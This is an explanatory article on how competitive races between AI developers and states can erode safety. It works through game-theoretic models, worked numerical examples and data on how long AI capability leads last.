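# When technology races make a technology less safe: prize, military value, reversibility and verifiability, from nuclear weapons to AI

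## What is a technology race, and how can it make a technology less safe?

A technology race is a competition in which the benefit of a technology depends on developing it before a rival or staying ahead of one. Drug companies race each other to market, and the United States and the Soviet Union raced to put people into space. Such races often serve the public well by bringing useful things sooner. They become a concern when the technology can do serious harm, because precautions take time. The competitor that is ahead (the leader) may lose its lead by taking them, and the one behind (the laggard) may see skipping them as a way to catch up.

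In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a 2019 paper from the AI company OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield use "race" to mean a competition in which the first company to arrive gets the largest reward and each later one gets less. Such a race doesn't need a finish line, since companies can compete for years simply to stay ahead. Being first is not always best, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and wait until the market and the regulations are clearer. Where those advantages are large, companies gain little from speed and are under little pressure to compromise on safety.

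An arms race is narrower than a technology race. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, under which two or more nations raise their military spending at abnormal rates because of their rivalry. Military budgets have historically grown by 4 to 5 percent a year in real terms, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10 percent. Two navies can be in an arms race while building only known types of ship, and chip makers can be in a technology race that doesn't involve weapons. Scharre found that military AI, at roughly 0.7 percent of the US defence budget in fiscal year 2020, did not meet Wallace's definition. He allowed that nations may well be in a technology race over AI, though others dispute that too.

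In a patent race, firms compete for one legal prize, the exclusive right to an invention. The main social cost is duplicated research. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) extend economists' models of such races by assuming that each advance raises the chance of a disaster that ends every firm's profits for good. In their model, how far the competitors push the technology before they stop matters more than which of them wins.

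### How much risk does racing add?

A dangerous technology would be dangerous even with only one developer. Fudenberg and Koh find that even a monopolist keeps advancing until the risk of disaster outweighs the extra profit, and that competitors go at least that far. The harm caused by a race is therefore the difference between the risk with racing and the risk without it.

To measure that difference, we need the hazard, which is the rate at which a disaster occurs per unit of time, given that it has not yet occurred. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month. Over a year, this adds up to 0.12, so the probability of a disaster is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent.

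Gan then compares three AI companies that race with the same three under a common rule on how much computing power each may put into research. The racing companies pass through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, the same stretch takes 69 months and the chance is 4.1 percent, so racing accounts for about 71 percentage points of the risk in this comparison. These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates of the real risk, because Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The common rule also maximises the companies' joint payoff and leaves out losses to everyone else, so the 4.1 percent does not show how much risk the public should accept.

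Slowing down does not always lower risk. Gan points out that if all the danger came from using existing systems, and the risk per month did not rise with their capability, each month of delay would add a month of exposure. Delay helps when people use the time to learn how to make the next step safer.

### Three routes from competition to harm

The most familiar way a race makes a technology less safe is by leading developers to cut safety effort, meaning the time, money, computing power or performance they give up to lower the chance of harm. Askell and colleagues describe how these cuts spread. When one company moves ahead by cutting its testing, its rivals cut theirs too, and all of them end up roughly where they started but with riskier products. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not cut safety in this way. Askell and colleagues think the most likely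 reason is that regulation, liability and customers already make drug companies pay for most of the harm they cause.

Under schedule pressure, the programme developing the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft with tilting rotors, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic effect called the vortex ring state. In April 2000 that effect caused a crash that killed 19 service members. Scharre cites the case as a warning about haste, but the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a rival. The case therefore links skipped tests to deaths but doesn't show whether competition makes people skip tests. In a laboratory race reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), though, participants who lagged chose the unsafe option more readily. Competition can make people more willing to take a risk even when they judge its size correctly.

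Developers can also test a new technology extensively and still deploy it before anyone understands the risks, because nobody yet knows what to test for. New machines, unlike mature ones, have no known accident rate. Even a slow project can hurry at the wrong stage. The American F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from concept to deployment, but it went into production before its first test flight. Competition gives developers a reason to hurry. US Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth, quoted in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, told the military that AI would be a race in which "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. Hurrying leaves less time for safety research, which makes a large difference in Gan's model. A year of that research cuts the hazard at every later stage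 to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise be, a figure he fitted to the same scenario.

Finally, a race can lead a developer to carry on after a warning has appeared, even though it sees the danger and would like to stop, because its rivals will carry on. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, and added that an enforceable agreement to slow down is very hard to reach. When automated trading causes a sudden fall in prices, stock markets use "circuit breakers" to halt trading for everyone at once, so no trader loses by stopping alone. Scharre notes that states have no regulator above them that could impose such a halt.

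### Who bears the harm

The Osprey crash killed the military's own people. When a racer suffers the harm itself, it has a reason to prevent that harm whether or not there is a race.

That reason weakens under a shared hazard, a risk that one competitor creates and that also falls on its rivals. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) points out that, with two firms, a disaster would end both firms' profits, so each firm's care for itself also protects the other. But this protection is weaker than it should be. With three equal companies, each counts only a third of the industry's loss when it decides how fast to go, a gap that Gan calls the hazard externality. People outside the industry may stand to lose much more, and the companies don't count those losses at all.

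A race can also lead to war between the racers, even if the technology works as intended. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) distinguishes three dangers to a state that races for AI far more intelligent than people: a rival may overtake it, the race may set off a war, and humanity may lose control of the AI. Fear of being overtaken drives the race. It can also tempt a state to attack before its rival's lead becomes permanent, and product testing does not reduce that temptation.

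### Two small games

Suppose two developers each choose to be careful or fast. The payoffs below describe two situations that differ only in the reward for being fast while the other side is careful.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 3 each | 3 each |
| One fast, one careful | fast gets 4, careful gets 0 | fast gets 2, careful gets 0 |
| Both fast | 1 each | 1 each |

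In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by going fast whether its rival is careful (4 points instead of 3) or fast (1 instead of 0). Both therefore go fast and get 1 point each, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if both were careful. Being more confident that the rival will be careful doesn't change this. If the rival is careful with probability p, being careful is worth 3p on average, while going fast is worth 4p + (1 − p) = 3p + 1, which is one point more for every value of p.

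Enforcement helps. Suppose an inspector fines every fast player 2 points. A fast player now gets 2 against a careful rival and −1 against a fast one, while a careful player gets 3 and 0, so care is better in both cases. But if the inspector catches only two offenders in five, the expected fine is 0.8, less than the one point that speed gains, and both sides race again. Repeated rounds can also encourage care, even without an inspector. A developer who switches to going fast gains 1 point today but loses 2 in every later round if the rival goes fast from then on, so restraint can hold when the chance of another round is at least one in three. Askell and colleagues expect repeated dealings to make cooperation easier for this reason, and they warn that very rapid progress in AI would bring the situation closer to a single round.

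In the assurance game, a developer who expects a careful rival does best by being careful, since care is worth 3 and speed 2. If it expects the rival to go fast, it does best by going fast too, since speed is then worth 1 and care 0. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one in which both sides are careful and one in which both race. If p is the probability that the rival is careful, care is worth 3p on average and speed 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, so care is the better choice when p is above one half. A developer should be careful if it puts that probability at 60 percent, and race if it puts it at 40 percent. Getting both sides to be careful doesn't require fines, but each needs good grounds to believe that the other will hold back.

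People disagree about which of these games describes AI. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, takes the harsher view that the race to build AI that matches people across most cognitive work is a prisoner's dilemma. An online essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, rejects that view. The remarks by Hassabis and Amodei do not settle the question, because players in both games prefer 3 each to 1 each, so a sincere wish for a joint pause fits either game. To tell which game applies, we would need to know what a company would do if its rivals had already stopped and nobody was checking.

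A shared risk of disaster can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Suppose that whenever either side goes fast, both suffer an expected loss of 2 from a possible disaster. If both are careful, each still gets 3. If only one goes fast, its payoff drops from 4 to 2 and the careful side's drops from 0 to −2. If both go fast, each gets −1. Each side now does best by being careful if its rival is careful and going fast if its rival goes fast, because the disaster would also hurt a careful side. With an expected loss of only half a point, the game would have remained a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh find the same division in a far more general model, where a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does when risk is low relative to profit, but prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops when risk is high. A shared danger can therefore remove the incentive to race against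 a careful rival, but both sides may still race because they don't trust each other to be careful.

### Four variables and five conditions

Askell and colleagues generalize this choice. The payoff is a when both sides are careful, b for being careful alone, c for being fast alone, and d when both are fast. If p is the probability that the other side is careful, being careful is rational when pa + (1 − p)b is greater than pc + (1 − p)d. Each of their five conditions for cooperation changes one of these variables: a higher p (High Trust), a higher a (Shared Upside), a higher b (Low Exposure), a lower c (Low Advantage) and a lower d (Shared Downside). The change from 4 to 2 in the table above affects only Low Advantage.

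These are conditions on payoffs and beliefs. Four features of a technology and its setting do much to determine them.

The winner's share of the prize affects both c and b. When the winner takes the whole prize, a competitor gains more by sprinting while the other is careful, and the careful loser gets nothing.

Military value is the extent to which a lead in the technology can be used as a means of force. It lowers b further because a state that falls behind may lose security as well as sales. Askell and colleagues wrote about companies and did not include a separate condition for military value.

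Reversibility is whether people can later undo a harm, a release, a pause or a lost lead. A developer risks less by pausing if it can easily call the pause off, and racing is worse for everyone if it could lead to a disaster that nobody can repair.

Verifiability is whether each side can reliably check that the other is complying with a limit, and do so soon enough to respond. It raises p when the rival really is careful, and it lowers c because a side caught cheating early has little time to build a lead.

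## What do formal models say about when racing lowers safety?

In the two small games, a developer is either careful or fast, and the payoffs are assumed. In other models, developers choose how much safety to give up, and the payoffs depend on how close the race is, how much the competitors mind losing and how many there are. In most of these models, competitors take more risk than they would jointly choose. Adding competitors makes this worse in some models but not in others, and nearly all the models are built on the assumption that safety slows a developer down.

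### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c (its skill and resources) and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and it does so with probability 1 − s. A winner with a safety level of 0.8 therefore has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster.

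A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team's payoff is 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how bad it thinks a rival's victory is. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap d. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by going just below s − d, and its payoff is then about s − d. If the laggard holds back, the leader wins and the laggard gets s(1 − e), which is the chance of no disaster multiplied by the value of losing safely. The laggard therefore holds back as long as

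s − d ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses s = d/e, or complete safety if d/e is more than 1. With a gap of 0.3, this gives:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1 | none |

The laggard never wins in this model, but it determines how safe the winner is. With e at 0.5, the laggard chooses a safety level of 0.3, which ties its score with the leader's, so the leader would lose if it took any more precautions. The participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* who took more risks when they were behind acted much like this laggard.

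A smaller gap makes the race more dangerous. With e at 1 and a gap of 0.1, the risk is 90 percent. If the teams are exactly level, they drop all precautions even when they barely mind losing, because each can win by being slightly less safe than the other. This result comes from assuming that the smallest difference in score decides the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses similar payoffs, with 1 for winning safely and 1 − W for losing safely, but makes the outcome partly random, so a small lead makes winning only somewhat more likely. It concludes that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on AI far more intelligent than people.

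Armstrong and his co-authors also vary how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum µ. When µ is large, the teams' capabilities usually differ by more than a team could gain by cutting safety, so the risk is low. When µ is close to 0, almost any advantage has to come from cutting safety, so every team drops its precautions. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest steering research towards approaches in which cutting safety brings little benefit, and reducing enmity through joint projects or shared discoveries.

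### Why knowing more about rivals can raise the risk

The same model gives different results depending on what the teams know. With e at 1 and µ at 2, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

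If the two teams that know nothing are both completely safe, neither has a reason to cut its safety. Cutting it by one percentage point raises a team's chance of winning by half a point (one point divided by µ), and winning is worth 1 more than losing. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds one point of disaster risk, or half a point on average, which cancels the gain. In general, teams that know nothing choose a safety level of µ/(en), capped at 1, where n is the number of teams.

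Once the teams know each other's capabilities, how much safety the leader can keep depends on the actual gap between them. With two teams and µ at 2, that gap is below 1 in three draws out of four, and in each of those the leader has to give up some safety. In the remaining quarter it can keep complete safety, but because safety can't go any higher, these draws don't make up for the dangerous ones.

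In this model, the risk is never higher when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own, than when they know more. But making every team's capability public is not always the most dangerous case. With two teams, e at 0.5 and µ at 1, the risk is 56 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent when both capabilities are public. A weak team that can't see its rival's capability takes large risks to be competitive, even when the rival is weaker still and the risk is unnecessary.

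These results concern knowledge of how capable a rival is, not whether it is keeping to an agreed limit, because the model contains no agreements. In practice the two kinds of knowledge may be hard to separate, since an inspector who checks a rival's compliance may also learn how close the race is. Armstrong and colleagues warn that keeping capabilities secret could get in the way of the trust an agreement needs.

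### Dividing the same resources among more firms

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds humans at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. They find that if more firms share the same total resources, they put more of that total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

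A much simpler example than theirs shows how this can happen. Suppose that n equal firms each divide a budget between speed and safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all the spending on speed. The chance that the winner causes a disaster equals the fraction of its budget that it spent on speed, so a winner that spent 20 percent on speed brings a 20 percent risk. The winner gains 1 if there is no disaster, and every firm loses 1 if there is one. When no firm can do better by changing its own budget, each spends a fraction (n − 1)/(3n − 1) on speed:

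| Number of firms | Spent on speed, and risk of disaster | Expected payoff to each firm | Payoff to a firm that stops while the others carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 27% | −0.09 | −0.27 |
| 10 | 31% | −0.24 | −0.31 |

A firm's own recklessness hurts it only when it wins. A firm wins half the time when there are two firms and a tenth of the time when there are ten, so the harm it can expect from cutting safety falls by four fifths. The benefit of extra speed also falls, because a small increase in speed is less likely to beat nine rivals than one, but only by about two thirds. Adding firms therefore makes speed more attractive.

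The table also shows what Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors call the critical market size. Firms expect to gain from AGI below this size, and above it they expect to lose but race anyway. In the simple example, the payoffs chosen make the critical size three firms. With four firms, each expects to lose 0.09 by racing, but a firm that stopped would expect to lose 0.27, because it would give up its chance of the prize and still be exposed to the others' disasters. Dziuda gives the same explanation in a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, the public policy school where two of the three authors work.

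This goes further than the earlier view of Askell and colleagues, who described a race to the bottom in which companies cut safety until winning is barely worthwhile. Companies that could escape the danger by leaving the race would have no reason to cut safety further, but they do so when leaving gives no protection.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which firms deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by it. In that model, a worse catastrophe makes the region larger. This is compatible with the assurance game, where a large enough shared danger gave each side a reason to be careful if the other was. In the simple example, raising the loss from a disaster from 1 to 3 makes four firms spend less on speed, which lowers the risk from 27 to 16 percent. But firms also race at a loss in more cases,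 because three firms that used to break even now lose 0.14 each.

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving firms more resources always brings AGI forward, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. UChicago Harris reports that when there are few firms, extra resources can make development safer, because the firms can then spend on safety as well as speed. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a market with few competitors. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that whether cheaper computing power makes AI safer depends on whether safety or performance improves faster as computing power increases.

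In the model, a firm can also slow its rivals by slowing down itself, if they believe it will keep to the slower pace, and every firm can end up better off. Bueno de Mesquita adds that AI companies that call for regulation may be acting out of self-interest, since a rule that binds everyone relieves the pressure on each of them.

### The most reckless competitor

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) presents a model in which one careless competitor can undo everyone else's caution. All the competitors deploy their systems side by side, and looser restrictions make a system stronger in the competition. A catastrophe follows if any system passes a danger point whose position nobody knows. The risk therefore depends only on the competitor with the loosest restrictions.

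A competitor that is more careful than its least careful rival lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it does better by loosening its restrictions to match that rival's. All competitors therefore end up equally reckless, even if some value winning much less than others. The competitor that values winning most determines how reckless they all become, because it gains the most from loosening its restrictions further than the rest.

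Suppose two competitors each value the prize at 1 percent of what they would lose in a catastrophe, and a system 10 percent stronger than its rival wins 57 percent of the time. In Polborn's worked example, where the risk rises in proportion to how loose the restrictions are, the chance of catastrophe is then about 0.7 percent. If one competitor instead values the prize at 10 percent of the loss, the chance rises to about 7 percent, even though the other's valuation has not changed. If a system 10 percent stronger than its rival also won 95 percent of the time, the chance would rise to 42 percent.

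These figures describe the safest outcome that the competitors can sustain. It is also always a stable outcome for everyone to drop all restrictions, since no competitor can reduce the risk by being careful alone. Polborn also assumes that loosening restrictions costs nothing in itself. If it required heavy investment, competitors with much less interest in winning might stay more careful, but the competitor who most wants to win would still set the overall risk.

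### Does adding racers make a race more dangerous?

In Polborn's model, a race between two competitors is more dangerous than a race among any larger number, as long as nobody values the prize more than avoiding catastrophe. He later reached the opposite answer with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda. When the keenest competitor values the prize at 10 percent of the loss from a catastrophe, going from two competitors to ten lowers the chance of catastrophe from 7 to 3 percent in the milder contest and from 42 to 21 percent in the more decisive one. A single developer would be safer than two competitors or ten.

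The models disagree because they differ in how much a competitor suffers from its own safety cut. In the simple example with n firms, only the winner can cause a disaster, so each added firm makes it less likely that a given firm's cut will matter. In Polborn's model, every system is in use, so a competitor that cuts safety further than the rest raises the risk whether or not it wins. Adding competitors does little to reduce this added risk, but it reduces the benefit of cutting safety, because a slightly stronger system is less likely to beat nine rivals than one.

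In the model of Armstrong and his co-authors, where again only the winner can cause a disaster, adding teams raises the risk both when all capabilities are public and when no team knows even its own. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk. With enmity between teams (e) at 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 19 to 44 percent if the importance of skill (µ) is 2, but lowers it from 3 to 1.3 percent if µ is 5. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and when skill matters a lot, the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

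Gan finds that the effect of adding companies to a race depends on where the hazard comes from. If the industry's total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of companies, each company races harder as others join. If each company adds its own hazard, each may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

Competitors can also learn from each other's accidents. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may deploy too early to gain the advantage of being first, or wait too long because they want a rival to try the technology before them. Deploying too early is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar.

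AI companies today sell competing systems at the same time, which is closer to Polborn's assumption. The other models fit better if the first company to reach some level of AI would leave the rest with nothing to compete for. The safest number of competitors therefore depends partly on whether AI development has such an endpoint, which can't be determined from theory alone.

### Short races and long ones

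Whether racing lowers safety also depends on how soon competitors expect the race to end. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who tend to copy whichever behaviour earns the most. Some developers always act safely, some always act unsafely, and others start safely and then copy their rival's last move. Each race has many rounds, with a small benefit in each round and a large prize at the end. Unsafe developers work faster but risk a setback that wipes out everything they have earned.

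In a short race, almost all the value is in the final prize. Suppose the prize is worth B, safe developers need W rounds to reach it, unsafe ones work f times as fast, and an unsafe developer suffers the setback with probability r. Two safe developers share the prize and earn B/(2W) each per round. Two unsafe ones earn f(1 − r) times as much. Both developers are therefore better off if both are safe than if both are unsafe when r is greater than 1 − 1/f, which is about 33 percent if unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast.

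But an unsafe developer facing a safe one wins the whole prize, so developers are still tempted to be unsafe when the risk is well above that point. For a developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, being safe is the better choice only when r is greater than 1 − 1/(3f), or 78 percent in this example. When the risk is between 33 and 78 percent, developers would all earn more if everyone were safe, but the population drifts towards being unsafe. Han and his co-authors recommend regulation in this range. Above 78 percent, developers are safe without regulation.

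They conclude that below 33 percent, everyone does better by being unsafe and regulation could do harm. That conclusion depends on counting only the accumulated earnings that developers lose in a setback and leaving out any larger loss to the public. Han and colleagues find the same three ranges when all the racers share the setback, but their calculation still leaves out the public. A 30 percent chance of disaster would be far too high for a technology that could kill bystanders.

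In a long race, the final prize adds little to each round's earnings, so speed matters less. When the risk of a setback is 60 percent, unsafe developers come to dominate short races, while safe developers and those that copy their rivals do better in long ones. In some long races developers are too cautious, because precautions can cost them more than they save when a setback is unlikely. Developers who believe the finish is close could therefore make a race more dangerous, even if they are wrong.

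### When safety helps a product sell

The assumption that safety always slows development has some support, but some safety work also makes a product better. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on the risks of general-purpose AI, notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. But a business may prefer, and pay more for, an AI system that follows instructions reliably and doesn't leak its data.

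A small change to the model of Armstrong and his co-authors shows how customer demand for safety could lower the risk. Suppose that a unit of safety lowers a team's score by k instead of 1, because the customers it attracts make up for some of the lost speed. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the laggard must now cut its own safety below s − d/k, and the leader can choose a safety level of d/(ke). With a gap d of 0.3 and enmity e of 1, the risk of disaster is 70 percent when k is 1, 40 percent when k is 0.5, and zero when k is 0.3. Halving k therefore helps exactly as much as halving enmity. If the customers make up for all of the lost speed, teams choose complete safety however much they dislike losing.

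This works only for the kind of safety that customers can recognise and want. Buyers notice a chatbot's mistakes, but they can't easily tell whether its developer has reduced a small chance of a catastrophe, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that companies have less reason to invest in preventing harms that are delayed, spread over many people or hard to trace. A company could respond by moving money from preventing disasters to improving reliability, and its product would seem safer while the larger risk grew. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, expects the effect to vary with companies' commercial strategies, some of which may increase customers' demand for safety and security while others may reduce it.

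*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) points out that the payoffs in the Armstrong model also assume a disaster harms everyone equally, and that this could hold even for a lesser accident if governments responded by banning the technology. Suppose instead that a disaster harms only the team that causes it and leaves the other team as well off as if it had lost without a disaster. With a gap of 0.3 and e at 0.5, the laggard then holds back until the leader's safety reaches 0.8, and the risk is 20 percent instead of 40. The laggard has less reason to compete because staying out of the race now protects it from the leader's mistakes. With e at 1, the risk stays at 70 percent, because a team that thinks losing is as bad as a disaster gains nothing from that protection.

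Most of these models also have a single finish line. But in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms keep adjusting their speed, and a leader that gets too far ahead of what is safe can pause until safety research or its rival catches up. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) replaces the race with an ordinary product market, in which several firms sell AI services that customers regard as partial substitutes. A firm with the second-best product can still make money. In the Armstrong model, this corresponds to a lower e, which means the leader can choose more safety with the same lead.

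## How much depends on the winner taking most of the prize?

When most of the reward in a technology race goes to one winner, each month gained is worth more. Suppose that finishing a month earlier raises a company's chance of winning by 2 percentage points. That month is worth $200 million to the company if the winner earns $10 billion more than the losers, and $2 billion if the winner earns $100 billion more.

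A prize that goes mostly to the winner makes a lead valuable only if arriving early helps a company win. If luck alone decided the winner, a month's lead would be worth nothing, even if the winner took everything.

One company could take most of the prize in AI if the first to offer a much better system wins customers who then stay with it. That advantage is small when customers can easily switch to a newer model. A technical lead could also grow, because a company with better AI can use it to speed up its own research. In the extreme case, a company or state could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all its rivals. The losers would then lose far more than sales, so enmity would rise along with the value of winning.

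### What a month is worth to a racing company

Gan's model quantifies this reasoning. In the model, the dangerous period begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Each also puts 5 percent into safety research and uses what remains to serve customers.

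A company that cuts its capability research arrives later, but the first cuts delay it fairly little. Reducing the share devoted to this research from 50 to 25 percent delays its arrival from 18 months to about 22, partly because its computing power keeps doubling every six months.

Each company tries to maximise

(chance of no catastrophe) × (discount for arriving late) × (B + pΠ),

where B is what every company receives if there is no catastrophe, Π is the extra prize for the winner, and p is the company's chance of winning it. Gan sets Π at three times B. The winner therefore receives four dollars out of every six and each loser receives one. A company that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins with a probability of 55 percent instead of 33.

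Now suppose all three companies are level and one considers arriving a month later. The discount reduces its expected payoff by 0.25 percent. Its chance of winning also falls by about 1.7 percentage points, which reduces the payoff by another 2.5 percent, for a total of 2.75 percent. The delay makes a catastrophe less likely, but only through the company's own research, which creates a third of the industry's hazard. The delay is therefore worthwhile only if the same delay by all three companies would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe by three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent, such as from 25 percent to roughly 27 percent.

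Under a common rule, all three arrive together and nobody's chance of winning changes. A month's delay then costs the industry only the 0.25 percent discount, so it is worthwhile for a benefit 33 times smaller. Gan compares the two cases with a third in which the companies still choose separately but speed doesn't help them win:

| | Computing power for capability research | Length of the dangerous stretch | Chance of catastrophe |
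|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The risk under the common rule falls to 4.1 percent only if the companies also raise the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5 to 25 percent. Most of the benefit also depends on a very long delay. If the common rule could delay arrival by no more than 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 percent.

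One company can't reduce the risk much alone. If it cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. Gan therefore expects little from voluntary pledges on speed, and he expects the White House Accord, which doesn't limit speed, not to slow the race.

### How much of the risk comes from the contest

Racing adds 69 percentage points of risk in Gan's main scenario. Making the prize independent of speed removes 63 of them, or more than 90 percent, so the contest for the prize seems to cause nearly all of the added risk.

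But the answer depends on which cause one removes first. If each company first has to count all the hazard it creates, while speed still helps it win, the risk falls from 75 to 33 percent. Ending the contest after that lowers the risk to 6 percent, and this second step accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. Averaged over the two orders, ending the contest accounts for 65 percent. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A company that ignores two thirds of the hazard it creates responds to the prize as if it were three times as attractive.

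When the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, removing the contest first closes 69 percent of the gap, but the average is 44 percent. So on average, the companies' disregard for the harm they do to each other explains more of the added risk than the prize does.

These percentages are also weak because Gan inferred, rather than measured, how much a month's lead improves a company's chance of winning. He assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, then worked out how strongly the prize must depend on speed for this to be worthwhile. At that pace, a company must be giving up a benefit of 8.3 percent for each month it gains. Discounting and the neglected hazard can justify giving up only 0.75 percent, so he attributed the rest to the contest. If companies hurry for some other reason, such as national rivalry, his estimate of the prize's effect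 includes the effect of that reason too.

Companies might also hurry because they think the danger is small. When Gan sets the risk at full speed below about 12 percent, discounting and the neglected hazard are enough, even without a contest, to make companies race at least as fast as he assumed. He notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, although those estimates were not specifically for development at full speed.

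The model is more useful for showing what would happen if the prize changed. Gan keeps the effect of a month's lead on the odds of winning fixed and varies the size of the prize. Converted into the winner's share of everything the three companies receive, his results are:

| Winner's share | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8% | 49% |
| 67% | 50% | 75% |
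| 83% | 95% (the maximum) | 81% |

The companies race much harder when the winner's share rises from half to two thirds. Above two thirds, they are already close to their top speed, so further increases add less risk.

### How long do AI leads last?

A lead that rivals soon erase is a poor guide to who will win. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from more than 50 tests into an index of AI capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. By June 2026, seventeen other models had taken the lead. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days. On Gan's assumptions, a seven-week lead over two evenly matched rivals would raise a company's chance of winning only from 33 to 36 percent.

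The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, a news report on these figures, says the lead changed hands 17 times. That overstates turnover among companies, because some new leaders replaced a model from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its o1 then led for 98, so OpenAI was ahead for more than six months. Epoch also counts any increase in the index as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. Companies' leads therefore lasted longer than the seven-week figure suggests, but they still ended within months.

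By November 2026 it was hard to say which company was ahead. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But on Arena, a website where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, Gemini 4 Carbon came first and Claude Fable 5.2 seventh. Only 26 points separated first place from tenth in the Arena ranking for 16 to 22 November, published in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese news site IT之家. On the usual scale for such ratings, people would prefer the first model to the tenth in about 54 percent of comparisons.

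Open-weight models limit what a leader can charge, because anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, up from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025. The four-month figure counts an open model as caught up when it is not clearly worse than the closed one. If it has to score higher, the lag is six months. The real gap may be wider, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies don't always release their best systems.

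Countries have kept their leads for longer than companies. According to Epoch AI, every model that has led its index since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin, a technology executive who has spent 35 years building businesses in China, puts the recent gap at two to three months. Graylin thinks the evidence shows that no country or company can hold a lasting lead.

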